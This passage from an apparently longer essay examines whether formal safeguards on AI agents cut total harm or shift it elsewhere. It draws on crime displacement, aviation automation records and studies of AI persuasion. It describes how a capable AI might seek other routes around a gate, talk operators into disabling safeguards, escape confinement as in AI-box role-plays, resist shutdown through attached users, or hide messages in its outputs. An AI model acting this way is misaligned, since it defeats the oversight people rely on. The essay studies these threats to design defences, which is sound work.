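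That is the best general evidence that *d* is usually well below 1 when offenders are people. Researchers can miss crime that moves far away or changes form, so true displacement may be higher. But many offenders take opportunities near places they know and don't spend weeks searching for alternatives. A passing thief who finds a car hard to steal may go home instead of looking for another.

### An AI that searches for openings

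A capable AI might search much more persistently than a thief. It could examine thousands of routes with little effort, run many copies of itself, and try again after each failure without getting tired or fearing prison. Omohundro expects powerful AI to find every flaw. On this view, Enders and Sandler's terrorists are a better guide to AI than Guerette and Bowers's burglars. Even the evidence on terrorists would understate the danger, because they had limited time and people.

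But persistence alone doesn't make displacement complete. Suppose an attacker tries *n* routes to the same harm, and each is open with probability *q*, independently of the others. Closing one of them prevents the harm only if it was open and all the others are shut. The fraction of the blocked harm that comes back is therefore the chance that at least one other route is open:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

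If each of ten routes is open with probability 1 percent, *d* is about 9 percent, even though the attacker tries them all. If that probability is 50 percent, *d* is 99.8 percent, and closing one route achieves almost nothing until the defenders have closed nearly all the others. The benefit of closing a route therefore depends mostly on whether another is probably open.

Critics think persuasion is such a route. If an AI has an 80 percent chance of talking someone into causing the same harm, *d* is at least 0.8 however well the engineers secure everything else. They can add that this chance will probably rise as models become more persuasive. Defenders answer that persuasion doesn't always lead to the same harm. The spending cap still holds if the agent fools the finance manager, and the red team in the HACMS tests couldn't reach the flight controls even from inside the helicopter. An attacker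 has far fewer alternatives when a proof covers the last step that many routes share.

Defenders can also say that much of the harm from AI agents may come from agents that aren't trying to cause it. Suppose an agent deletes a log because that is the quickest way to finish a job. If the gate blocks the deletion, the agent may look for another way to delete the log, but it may also finish the job properly. An agent whose goal is to cause harm would replace the blocked action with another harmful one, so displacement should be much higher in that case.

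Current evidence doesn't settle whether removing one kind of failure lowers the total or shifts it. Verizon found that fewer than 2.5 percent of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved rare or new techniques. This suggests that criminals with AI still mostly use familiar techniques, but it is weak evidence of what an AI would do if those techniques were blocked. People were choosing the targets, the data covers incidents only up to October 2025, and criminals have little reason to invent new techniques while old ones work.

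For now, it seems reasonable to expect little displacement when an agent makes mistakes, and a moderate amount when it takes shortcuts to finish a task. When a capable agent is determined to cause a particular harm and can do so through people, a cautious regulator should assume that most of the blocked harm will occur by another route. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for the adversary that Tegmark and Omohundro fear most, and weaker for the agents that companies already use, to the extent that those agents cause harm by mistake.

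### Measuring displacement directly

An experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers would set up a simulated company with an AI agent, a payment system and volunteers playing the staff. They would add a proven gate to a randomly chosen subset of runs, then count serious harm by every route in all runs, including emails that persuade the staff and requests that exploit gaps in the policy.

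Suppose that in 100 runs without the gate, the agent causes harm 40 times through forbidden requests and 10 times by manipulating someone. In 100 runs with the gate, it never causes harm through forbidden requests but does so 30 times by manipulating someone. The gate blocks 40 cases of harm, but manipulation replaces 20 of them, so *d* is 0.5. The total still falls from 50 to 30.

The experiment would need some runs in which the agent has an ordinary job and others in which it is told to cause harm by any means, because *d* probably differs between them. To separate the benefit of the proof from the benefit of having a gate, it would also need a third group of runs with a gate that engineers had tested but not proved correct. HACMS had no such group. The agent must also have enough time to look for alternatives. If it gets only one attempt, the researchers will find little displacement,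 even if they would have found much more with a hundred attempts.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If *d* stayed well below 1 as the models improved and had more time to search, the critics would have much less reason to worry about displacement. If it rose towards 1 in the runs with harmful instructions, a proof about one route would offer little protection against a hostile AI until someone found a way to close the others. The experiment would measure only simulated harm, and an agent that follows harmful instructions may search differently from one with harmful goals of its own. Even so, a measured value of *d* would be a better basis for a safety case than an analogy with burglars or hijackers.

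## Human error in accident records after automation matured

Engineers have been automating aircraft, trains and cars for decades, and investigators have recorded what still went wrong. Many read those records as evidence that people are the main cause of accidents once automation matures. In a research plan for 2013, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, listed pilot error as a primary factor in 66 to 75 percent of all accidents. *Internal and external risk factors analysis on pilot precondition in Indonesia* attributes 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents and serious incidents to human error. If AI goes the same way, proofs will deal with machine failures and people will cause most of the remaining harm, as the critics predict.

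These figures are all shares, though, and the share of accidents attributed to human error can rise while the rate of those accidents falls. We need both the share and the rate to find out what automation did to human error.

### Four generations of airliner

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit automation. It averages accident rates over ten years because a single year has too few accidents to show a trend.

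| Generation and first year | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft written off per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1952) | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 (1964) | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 (1980) | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 (1988) | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 0.10 |

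The figures for the first two generations date from the end of their service, and the others run to 2025. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's commands go to a computer that moves the control surfaces. The computer can block a command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, for example by causing a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

Much of this technology protects against mistakes by pilots. In an accident called controlled flight into terrain, the crew flies an aircraft into the ground while it is under their control, usually because they don't know where they are. The rate of fatal accidents of this kind was 87 percent lower in the third generation, which brought map displays and terrain warnings, than in the second. The rate of fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight was 91 percent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. For the ten years to 2025,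 Airbus counts no fatal accident of either kind in a fourth-generation aircraft. Automation therefore kept many human errors from causing deaths, as well as fixing problems with the machines.

Each category's share of fatal accidents can be misleading, because someone who saw only the shares might think that pilots had become the problem and miss how far the rates had fallen. In the same data, the rate of fatal flights into terrain fell by 94 percent over the past twenty years, and the rate of fatal losses of control fell by 72 percent. The ratio of losses of control to flights into terrain therefore more than quadrupled, even though both became rarer. Loss of control is now the largest category, with 32 percent of the fatal accidents since 2005, compared with 18 percent each for flight into terrain and running off the runway, and 5 percent for failures of the aircraft's systems.

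Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows a similar decline. The rate of fatal accidents was 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade, while airlines made 22 percent more flights. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in the later decade, with 1,115 deaths on board. Six of the accidents were losses of control, which caused 428 of the deaths, and only one was a flight into terrain.

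We can't credit automation with the whole improvement. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and it has an interest in the comparison because it made the aircraft for 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Accident rates also vary with where aircraft fly. In Boeing's figures for 2016–2025, airlines from western and central Africa had about 23 accidents of all kinds per million departures, compared with 0.65 for those from Asia and the Pacific. If newer aircraft mostly go to airlines with better maintenance and airports, their accident rates will make the technology look safer than it is.

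The clean record of the fourth generation also depends on when the count starts and what it includes. An AirAsia A320 stalled and crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014, killing 162 people, a year before the ten-year period begins. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260, because investigators hadn't determined the cause.

### Fewer pilot errors, but as many mishaps

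Measuring pilot error itself requires reading the accident reports. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 mishaps on US airline flights from 1983 to 2002. Mishaps were events that seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft, including injuries in turbulence and collisions at the gate. An experienced commercial pilot read every report and recorded which errors the investigators had identified.

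| Period | Share involving pilot error | Mishaps with pilot error per 10 million flights | Mishaps without it per 10 million flights | Total per 10 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–87 | 42% | 14.2 | 19.8 | 34.0 |
| 1988–92 | 36% | 10.2 | 17.9 | 28.1 |
| 1993–97 | 31% | 10.9 | 24.2 | 35.1 |
| 1998–2002 | 25% | 8.5 | 25.2 | 33.7 |

The share of mishaps involving pilot error fell, whereas the usual account predicts a rise. The rate of these mishaps also fell by 40 percent, though less steadily. Between the second and third periods, the rate rose slightly while the share fell, because other mishaps increased faster. Baker and colleagues warn against relying on proportions for this reason.

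Pilots improved most at tasks where they had received new help. Mishaps involving bad decisions about the weather fell by 76 percent, and those involving poor teamwork in the cockpit by 68 percent. Baker and colleagues think cockpit displays and training in teamwork probably account for part of these declines. Mishaps due to carelessness, such as skipping an item on a checklist, showed no trend.

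The total hardly changed, however, because mishaps with pilot error fell by 5.7 per 10 million flights and those without it rose by 5.4. The increase came from mishaps to aircraft that were parked or that a tug was pushing back from the gate, which rose by 6.6 per 10 million flights. Better decisions by pilots, about thunderstorms for example, did not cause these ground mishaps, so it would be wrong to treat the increase as displacement and put *d* at about 0.95. Baker and colleagues suggest that traffic had outgrown the airports.

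The new mishaps were also much less deadly. The captain died in 11.8 percent of mishaps in the first period and 1.6 percent in the last. Multiplied by the mishap rates, these percentages give a fall from about 4 captains killed per 10 million flights to about 0.5. Nearly all of this progress is lost when a dented wing and a crash each count as one mishap.

Baker and colleagues looked only for errors by pilots, and they point out that a mishap without pilot error may still involve mistakes by ground staff or air traffic controllers. The study therefore doesn't show that human error in general became less important, since some of it may have just moved from pilots to people on the ground.

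### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation might make the remaining human errors worse. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator then has to do whatever the designer couldn't automate, which tends to be the hardest part, and take over when the automation fails.

Automation also makes people worse at these tasks. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose the skill. If they have to take over suddenly, they lack the knowledge of its current state that they would have had from running it. Even a motivated person can't watch for rare faults for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

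Bainbridge's argument implies that each takeover becomes more dangerous, but not that accidents become more common. The rate of accidents from failed takeovers is the number of takeovers per flight multiplied by the chance that the pilot mishandles one. In an invented example, pilots at first take over on one flight in a thousand and mishandle one takeover in a thousand, which makes one accident per million flights. Better automation then reduces takeovers to one flight in 100,000, but pilots who are out of practice mishandle one in a hundred. The rate falls to one accident per ten million flights, even though pilots are ten times as likely to mishandle a takeover. If accidents from all other causes fell from one per million flights to one per hundred million, the share due to failed takeovers would rise from 50 to 91 percent. Bainbridge can therefore be right about people while automation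 is still making flying much safer.

The best-known case of this kind is Air France 447. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The stall protection also stopped working because it relied on the same sensors. The crew had little practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude. They stalled an aircraft that could still fly and didn't recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

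For broader evidence, the FAA and the airline industry brought together regulators, manufacturers, pilots and researchers. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on the following sources:

- 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide since 1996
- 734 reports that American pilots and controllers had submitted about their own experiences
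- observations by trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights
- interviews with eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organization

More than 60 percent of the accidents involved an error in flying the aircraft by hand, such as a wrong response to a stall or a failure to watch the speed after the automatic throttle had switched off. In 27 percent, the crew had selected the wrong automation mode. In more than half, investigators judged that the pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. In about a quarter, the pilots had trusted the automation too much.

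These percentages come from accidents the group chose because they concerned control of the flight path, so errors in controlling it were bound to feature heavily. The group warns that the percentages don't represent how often such errors occur. Nearly every organization interviewed also mentioned a possible decline in skills, but few could offer direct evidence of one because airlines don't usually collect it.

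Ordinary flights give better evidence that rare tasks are hard. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. They did so in only 3 percent of unstable approaches, and when they did, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flap position, 98 percent of the time. Every airline pilot learns this standard manoeuvre, but few get much practice at it on real flights.

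Accident records also leave out the malfunctions that crews handle successfully. The working group found that aircraft malfunctions occurred on 20 percent of the ordinary flights, and the crews dealt with them. Malfunctions featured in more than half of the major incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents, and the group regards those incidents as cases in which pilots prevented something worse. Suppose a fault occurs a hundred times, and pilots save the aircraft ninety-five times and mishandle the other five. An accident database would contain five crashes and could attribute every one to human error. Without the pilots, there would be a hundred crashes. We therefore can't tell from a high share of human error among accidents whether people make the system more or less safe.

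### The locked cockpit door

None of these figures includes deliberate crashes by pilots. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain called, knocked and then tried to break the door down. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

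After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Crew members outside the cockpit can enter an emergency code on a keypad in case both pilots are unconscious. The door then opens after a short delay unless someone in the cockpit blocks it. A hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so the designers gave the final decision to whoever is in the cockpit, assuming that anyone already there could be trusted.

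The aircraft's other systems were designed on the same assumption. The autopilot carried out a valid command from an authorized user, and the fly-by-wire protections did not activate because the aircraft stayed within its safe limits. The terrain warning sounded before the impact but could not change the aircraft's course. Such warnings are part of the technology that made accidental flights into terrain so rare, but they work only when the pilot wants to avoid a crash.

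Other pilots have used the door in the same way. In 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and flew the aircraft into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. The next year, an Ethiopian co-pilot locked out his captain and flew to Geneva, where he asked for asylum and nobody was hurt. Before such doors, colleagues could sometimes step in. When a Japan Airlines captain put engines into reverse just before landing in 1982, the rest of the crew struggled with him, and 150 of the 174 people on board survived. But intervention did not always work. American investigators found that the relief co-pilot of EgyptAir 990 put the aircraft into a dive in 1999, though Egypt disputed this. The captain got back to his seat but couldn't save the aircraft, and 217 people died.

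The cockpit door may still have been worth fitting. The attacks of 2001 killed nearly three thousand people and nobody has repeated them, although airport screening and passenger behaviour changed at the same time. If the door prevented even one such attack, it saved many more lives than the 183 lost on the Germanwings and Mozambican flights. But the door that blocked hijackers also made it easier for a pilot to do harm. The earlier formula for displacement does not cover this case, because the hijackers did not find another route.

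Europe's aviation regulator responded by recommending that two people be in the cockpit at all times, and later let airlines decide after assessing the risk. A more drastic response would be to install a system, like the one in some American fighter jets, that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Like the spending cap on the company's agent, it would work whatever the person in charge intended. But it would also take control away from an honest pilot whenever its sensors were wrong.

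The share of airline deaths caused by pilots' deliberate acts is hard to determine. Airbus excludes suicide from its accident statistics and Boeing excludes hostile acts, so neither counts the Germanwings crash. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* identified 14 crashes that American investigators attributed to suicide, but all were in general aviation, which covers private flying and training. For airlines, the share should have grown even if pilots hadn't changed, because accidental fatal crashes per flight fell by 60 percent from one decade to the next. If the rate of deliberate crashes stayed constant, they would have become two and a half times as common relative to accidental ones.

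For 2016–2025, the share of deaths caused by pilots' deliberate acts depends mainly on two disasters missing from Boeing's count of 1,115 deaths. In 2022, a China Eastern airliner dived into a hillside, killing 132 people. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had done it on purpose, but the Chinese investigators' interim reports didn't confirm this. The Air India crash killed 241 people on board. Its preliminary report found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off, but didn't explain why. Adding both crashes to Boeing's count gives 1,488 deaths. Deliberate acts by pilots would account for none of these if neither crash was deliberate, 9 percent if only the Chinese one was, and 25 percent if both were. The total excludes deaths on aircraft that armed forces shot down.

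### Trains and cars

Automatic train protection guards against driver error by applying the brakes if a driver passes a red signal or, in more advanced versions, goes too fast. In *Fatal Train Accidents on Europe's Railways* (2011), the statistician Andrew Evans studied collisions and derailments from 1980 to 2009, when many European railways were installing such systems. He estimated that the rate of fatal accidents per train-kilometre fell by 6.3 percent a year from 1990, or about 70 percent in total by 2009.

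However, the mix of causes appeared to stay the same over the twenty years, so the shares alone do not show the improvement. Trains passing red signals remained the most frequent cause of fatal collisions and derailments. If automatic protection had produced most of the improvement, the share of accidents from this cause should have fallen. Either the protection reached too few lines to change the mix, or railways were reducing accidents from every other cause just as fast.

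Automatic protection against train drivers' errors also does not prevent errors by people who can override it. At Bad Aibling in Germany in 2016, twelve people died after a signaller who had been playing a game on his phone sent two trains towards each other on a single track. The line had automatic protection, but he overrode it with a special signal that authorizes drivers to pass a red light.

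The most quoted figure for driver error in road crashes is 94 percent, from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015), a short statistical summary from the American road safety agency. The agency's investigators studied 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and assigned each a "critical reason". Nationally, the critical reason was assigned to the driver in an estimated 94 percent of crashes, and to vehicles, surroundings and unknown reasons in about 2 percent each.

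Singh explains that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events and isn't meant to identify the cause of the crash or assign blame. Companies and officials nonetheless used the number to suggest that self-driving cars could prevent 94 percent of crashes. Jennifer Homendy, head of the board that investigates American transport accidents, asked the road safety agency to stop using it because, she said, it hides the part played by road design, vehicle design and speed limits. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, estimated that automated cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if all they did was see better than people and never fall asleep or drink, since many other crashes come from choices such as driving too fast.

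The human share of crashes has also been a poor measure of progress. A study of crashes in Indiana in the 1970s, using different methods, found human factors to be a probable cause in 93 percent of them. At that time, more than 3 people died on American roads for every hundred million miles driven. By the time of the crashes in Singh's survey, that rate had fallen by more than half, to about 1.4, but the human share was practically unchanged. Seat belts, stronger cars and better roads had made the same mistakes less deadly.

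### Who gets the blame for a design

An accident has many causes, and someone has to decide which ones to record in the database. James Reason argued in *Human Error* (1990) that operators usually inherit faults that others created through poor design, bad maintenance or careless management. He called those earlier faults latent and the operator's final slip active. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that investigators should treat the label "human error" as the start of an investigation. What the operator did usually made sense given what they knew at the time, and the investigator should find out why. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the choice of a root cause is largely arbitrary, and that accidents can occur when every component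 works as intended but the design as a whole fails to keep the system safe.

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the clearest recent example. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor reading was wrong and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

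In its safety assessment, Boeing had treated the pilots as the backup. It assumed they would recognize unwanted movement of the tail and counter it within about four seconds, then follow an existing procedure to switch off the motor responsible. American accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, all at once. The Lion Air pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

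An investigator could truthfully write that both crews failed to carry out the right procedure in time, or that Boeing relied on crews to respond in a way it had never tested under realistic conditions. The software, MCAS, did what its designers had specified, so proving that the code met its specification wouldn't have prevented either crash. Official bodies still disagreed after more than three years of inquiry. The Ethiopian investigators' final report concentrated on MCAS, and their American counterparts agreed about the software but complained that the report didn't adequately cover the crew's performance.

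The ambiguity remains in the manufacturers' statistics. Boeing's regional tables class the Ethiopian crash as a system or component failure. They list no such failure for Asia and the Pacific, so the Lion Air crash must be one of that region's two losses of control. Airbus, following the international definitions, reserves the loss-of-control category for cases not primarily due to a system failure. Two crashes involving the same faulty design are therefore in different categories, and people use those categories to separate technical causes from human ones. The decade had only 31 fatal accidents, so moving one changes a category's share by about three percentage points. The Lion Air crash accounts for 189 of the 428 deaths under loss of control.

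Tracing an accident's causes further back helps only up to a point. Every aircraft has a designer, so an investigator who goes back far enough will find a human decision behind every accident, and the human share will be 100 percent. Reason himself asked in a 1999 paper whether investigators were looking too widely for causes. Organizations without accidents also have tired staff, tight budgets and imperfect manuals, so finding these after a crash doesn't show that they caused it. It is more useful to ask what would have prevented the accident at a reasonable cost. For the 737 MAX, Boeing eventually changed MCAS to compare two sensors and push the nose down only once per event. The remedy also included retraining pilots, but the redesign made the aircraft much less dependent on their reactions.

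### From aircraft to AI

These records weaken any argument that technical safeguards for AI achieve little simply because human error contributes to a high share of failures. Aviation cut its fatal accident rate by 60 percent in a decade when loss of control remained the leading cause of deaths. The records also count against assuming that a failure involving a person needs a remedy aimed at people. Terrain warnings and flight limits reduced the harm from pilots' mistakes, although pilots still made them. Similarly, a company whose finance manager approves fraudulent suppliers might do better to cap payments than to retrain the manager.

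Airlines became safer through a mixture of tested equipment, training, regulation and investigation, and the accident statistics don't separate out the effect of formal verification. At most, they show that engineers can reduce the total number of accidents by preventing some kinds, whatever method they use.

The comparison with AI is weak for other reasons too. An autopilot does a narrow job that engineers have defined in advance, and it doesn't argue with the pilot, whereas an AI agent may write the messages that its human overseer relies on. Airline pilots train for years and must keep passing tests, while almost anyone can use a chatbot. Aviation also learns from enormous experience with machines that change slowly. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. After a crash, the aviation industry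 can still investigate and improve, which might not be true after the catastrophes that worry the critics.

The most important difference is that nearly all the accidents in these statistics were unintended, partly because the compilers removed the intentional ones. The critics' case is about capable AI systems that might look for ways around safeguards, and about authorized people who intend harm. The Germanwings crash comes closest to that, and its safeguards either did nothing or helped the attacker. But airlines have had only a handful of such crashes, too few to tell whether they are becoming more or less frequent.

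## Harm through persuasive outputs

Unlike the Germanwings co-pilot, who set the fatal descent himself, an AI that works through persuasion never has to give the harmful command, because it persuades someone with the authority to give it.

The company's gate lets through an email that tricks the finance manager into approving a fraudulent supplier, because any rule that blocked it would also block an honest email about a genuine supplier. The two emails differ only in whether their claims are true. The manager then decides freely and updates the supplier list with his own login. This is why Moon and Varshney leave manipulation out of their containment theorem.

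How much this gap matters depends on what AI can persuade people to do. Researchers have good measurements of how far it can shift opinions, but hardly any of whether it can get someone to do something dangerous.

### How far AI shifts opinions

Much of the evidence comes from conversations about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports on experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. On average, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would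 raise it by 15.9 points.

The models were most persuasive when they gave the most information, and each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasion could matter much more, and it raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI therefore doesn't have to come from a leading developer with a safety case.

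Persuasion didn't depend on lying either. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Even if a gate could check every factual claim, it would probably leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with people who are good at persuading. The experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and nobody was told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Human persuaders who were chosen at random could win £10, and the others could win up to £1,000. The first three experiments measured opinions on political issues, with a non-political chat as the comparison.

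| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to it.

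The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This suggests a use for proof that neither side has emphasized. A gate can enforce limits on the length and timing of messages without interpreting their content, so an engineer could prove that an agent never exceeds those limits. On these figures, such limits would remove about 30 percent of the AI's persuasive effect, but it would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

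The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These two papers share a lead author and several co-authors, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first. Other teams have found that AI can match or beat ordinary online workers at persuasion, which fits the first row of the table. The comparison with experts is more limited because it covers text conversations between strangers, with paid participants. A colleague whom the finance manager has known for years might be harder for an AI to beat.

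### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

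This should reassure anyone worried about a single conversation permanently changing someone's politics, but it is less reassuring about decisions that take effect at once. When the researchers offered the donors a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, but the charity already had the money from the first round. Similarly, if the finance manager approves a fraudulent supplier and regrets it a few days later, the payment may already have gone out.

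Repetition could also matter. An employee might talk to the company's agent every day, whereas most of these measurements follow a conversation of about 15 minutes. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it is not yet known whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

### From an opinion to a safeguard

An AI would have to do more than change an opinion to cause a catastrophe through persuasion. It might have to reach an operator who can switch off a safeguard, talk them into doing so, and cause the harm before anyone switches the safeguard back on. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it, but their experiments don't test this.

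A 13-point rise in average agreement also doesn't mean that 13 percent of people would do what an AI asked. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is cheap and socially approved. An operator who disables a safeguard may be breaking a rule and risking their job, and can ask a colleague first. But operators may depend on the AI for information about whether the safeguard is needed. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

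There is some evidence closer to this situation, though it is weak:

- *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate as a way to oversee AI, with models arguing before a judge. Its results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That would help an overseer who hears from a second AI, but the questions were subjective ones and no safeguard was at stake.
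- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has played the part of a confined AI in typed conversations with volunteers who were supposed to keep it confined. He and others who tried this persuaded several volunteers to let the AI out, some with real money at stake. But these were a few role-plays with human persuaders, and Yudkowsky has kept his transcripts private.
- A LessWrong user, abramdemski, in *abramdemski's shortform*, passes on the claim that GPT-4o resisted shutdown in real life, because users who had grown attached to it got OpenAI to bring it back. This is a second-hand account, and customers often complain when a company withdraws a product they like. It does suggest that people can reverse a shutdown without the model breaking through any barrier.

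An AI that can approach many people may need only one of them to agree. Suppose it asks 200 employees to disable a safeguard, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 percent. But people who refuse may also report the request. If a tenth of them do, and the company shuts the AI down at the first report, its chance of success falls to about 9 percent, however many people it can ask. These figures are invented, but they show that the reporting rate can matter as much as how persuasive the AI is.

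A proof can help here by establishing that the safeguard stays on unless two people approve its removal. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of both agreeing would be 1 percent. The actual chance would probably be higher, because the AI could send them both the same argument.

Critics can point to strong evidence that AI is persuasive, but they still have to guess how often persuasion would lead to catastrophe. The missing evidence would come from an experiment in which trained operators control a simulated safeguard and earn a bonus for keeping it on. Researchers would tell an AI to persuade the operators to remove the safeguard, then record how many gave in and how many reported the attempt.

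### Limiting what the AI can choose

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes accepting only provably unique answers. This avoids guesswork about how an answer might affect people, because the limit of one bit per answer holds whatever the effect.

A request for the prime factors of a large number, in ascending order, has only one correct answer, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list. The answer may run to hundreds of digits, but the question determines every one, so the AI can't use them to flatter or frighten the reader. It also can't hide a message in them, which is called steganography and is the threat Ammann had in mind.

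After *N* questions, the AI could have produced any of 2<sup>*N*</sup> patterns of answering and declining, so it has conveyed at most *N* bits. If each question has *k* acceptable answers instead of one, the AI can convey up to log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits per question by choosing among them, or log<sub>2</sub>(*k* + 1) bits if it can also decline. The two limits are almost the same when *k* is large.

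A 200-word message carries about 2,000 bits, assuming roughly ten bits per English word. In the 2025 experiments, reading a message of that length from GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 7 points.

| Acceptable answers per question | Most bits per use | Uses needed to convey 2,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 200 |
| 1 million | about 20 | about 100 |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | about 100 | about 20 |

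The last row is more plausible than it looks. An engineering design with a hundred minor details, each with two options that meet the specification, has 2<sup>100</sup> acceptable versions. By choosing among these options, an AI could encode a short letter across twenty such designs, though a reader would need to know the code.

Ammann allows for cases where uniqueness is too hard to prove. The developer could instead set an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice, which is the average amount of information the choice conveys. Proving that there are at most *k* acceptable answers would set such a limit without any assumptions about how the AI chooses.

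Even a few bits of output can do a lot of harm if people act on them. Suppose a company asks an AI to certify eight designs for a control system, and the AI certifies only one. The company will probably build that one. All eight may meet the specification, but the AI could have picked the one with a dangerous flaw that the specification doesn't rule out. The AI conveyed at most eight bits and didn't persuade anyone in the ordinary sense. Limiting the number of bits also doesn't protect against a user who intends harm from the start and asks for a dangerous answer.

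### Can anyone model human psychology soundly?

A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis replied to Ammann that they expected her approach to fail against AI that can exploit human psychology. They asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of that psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it.

Another commenter tried to answer using Ammann's article. The model of psychology would assume that people are safe from any attack of fewer than *N* bits but might do anything after receiving more. Each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, so people would have to stop before the *N*th use. If the threshold is right, this model is a sound overapproximation of human behavior, and it needs no theory of how persuasion works.

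The same commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*, and thought it would depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. If several AIs can coordinate, they would have to share one limit. Among other ways to find *N*, the commenter suggested using the first few bits to work out higher safe values. That seems circular, because people would rely on the AI to tell them how much of its output is safe.

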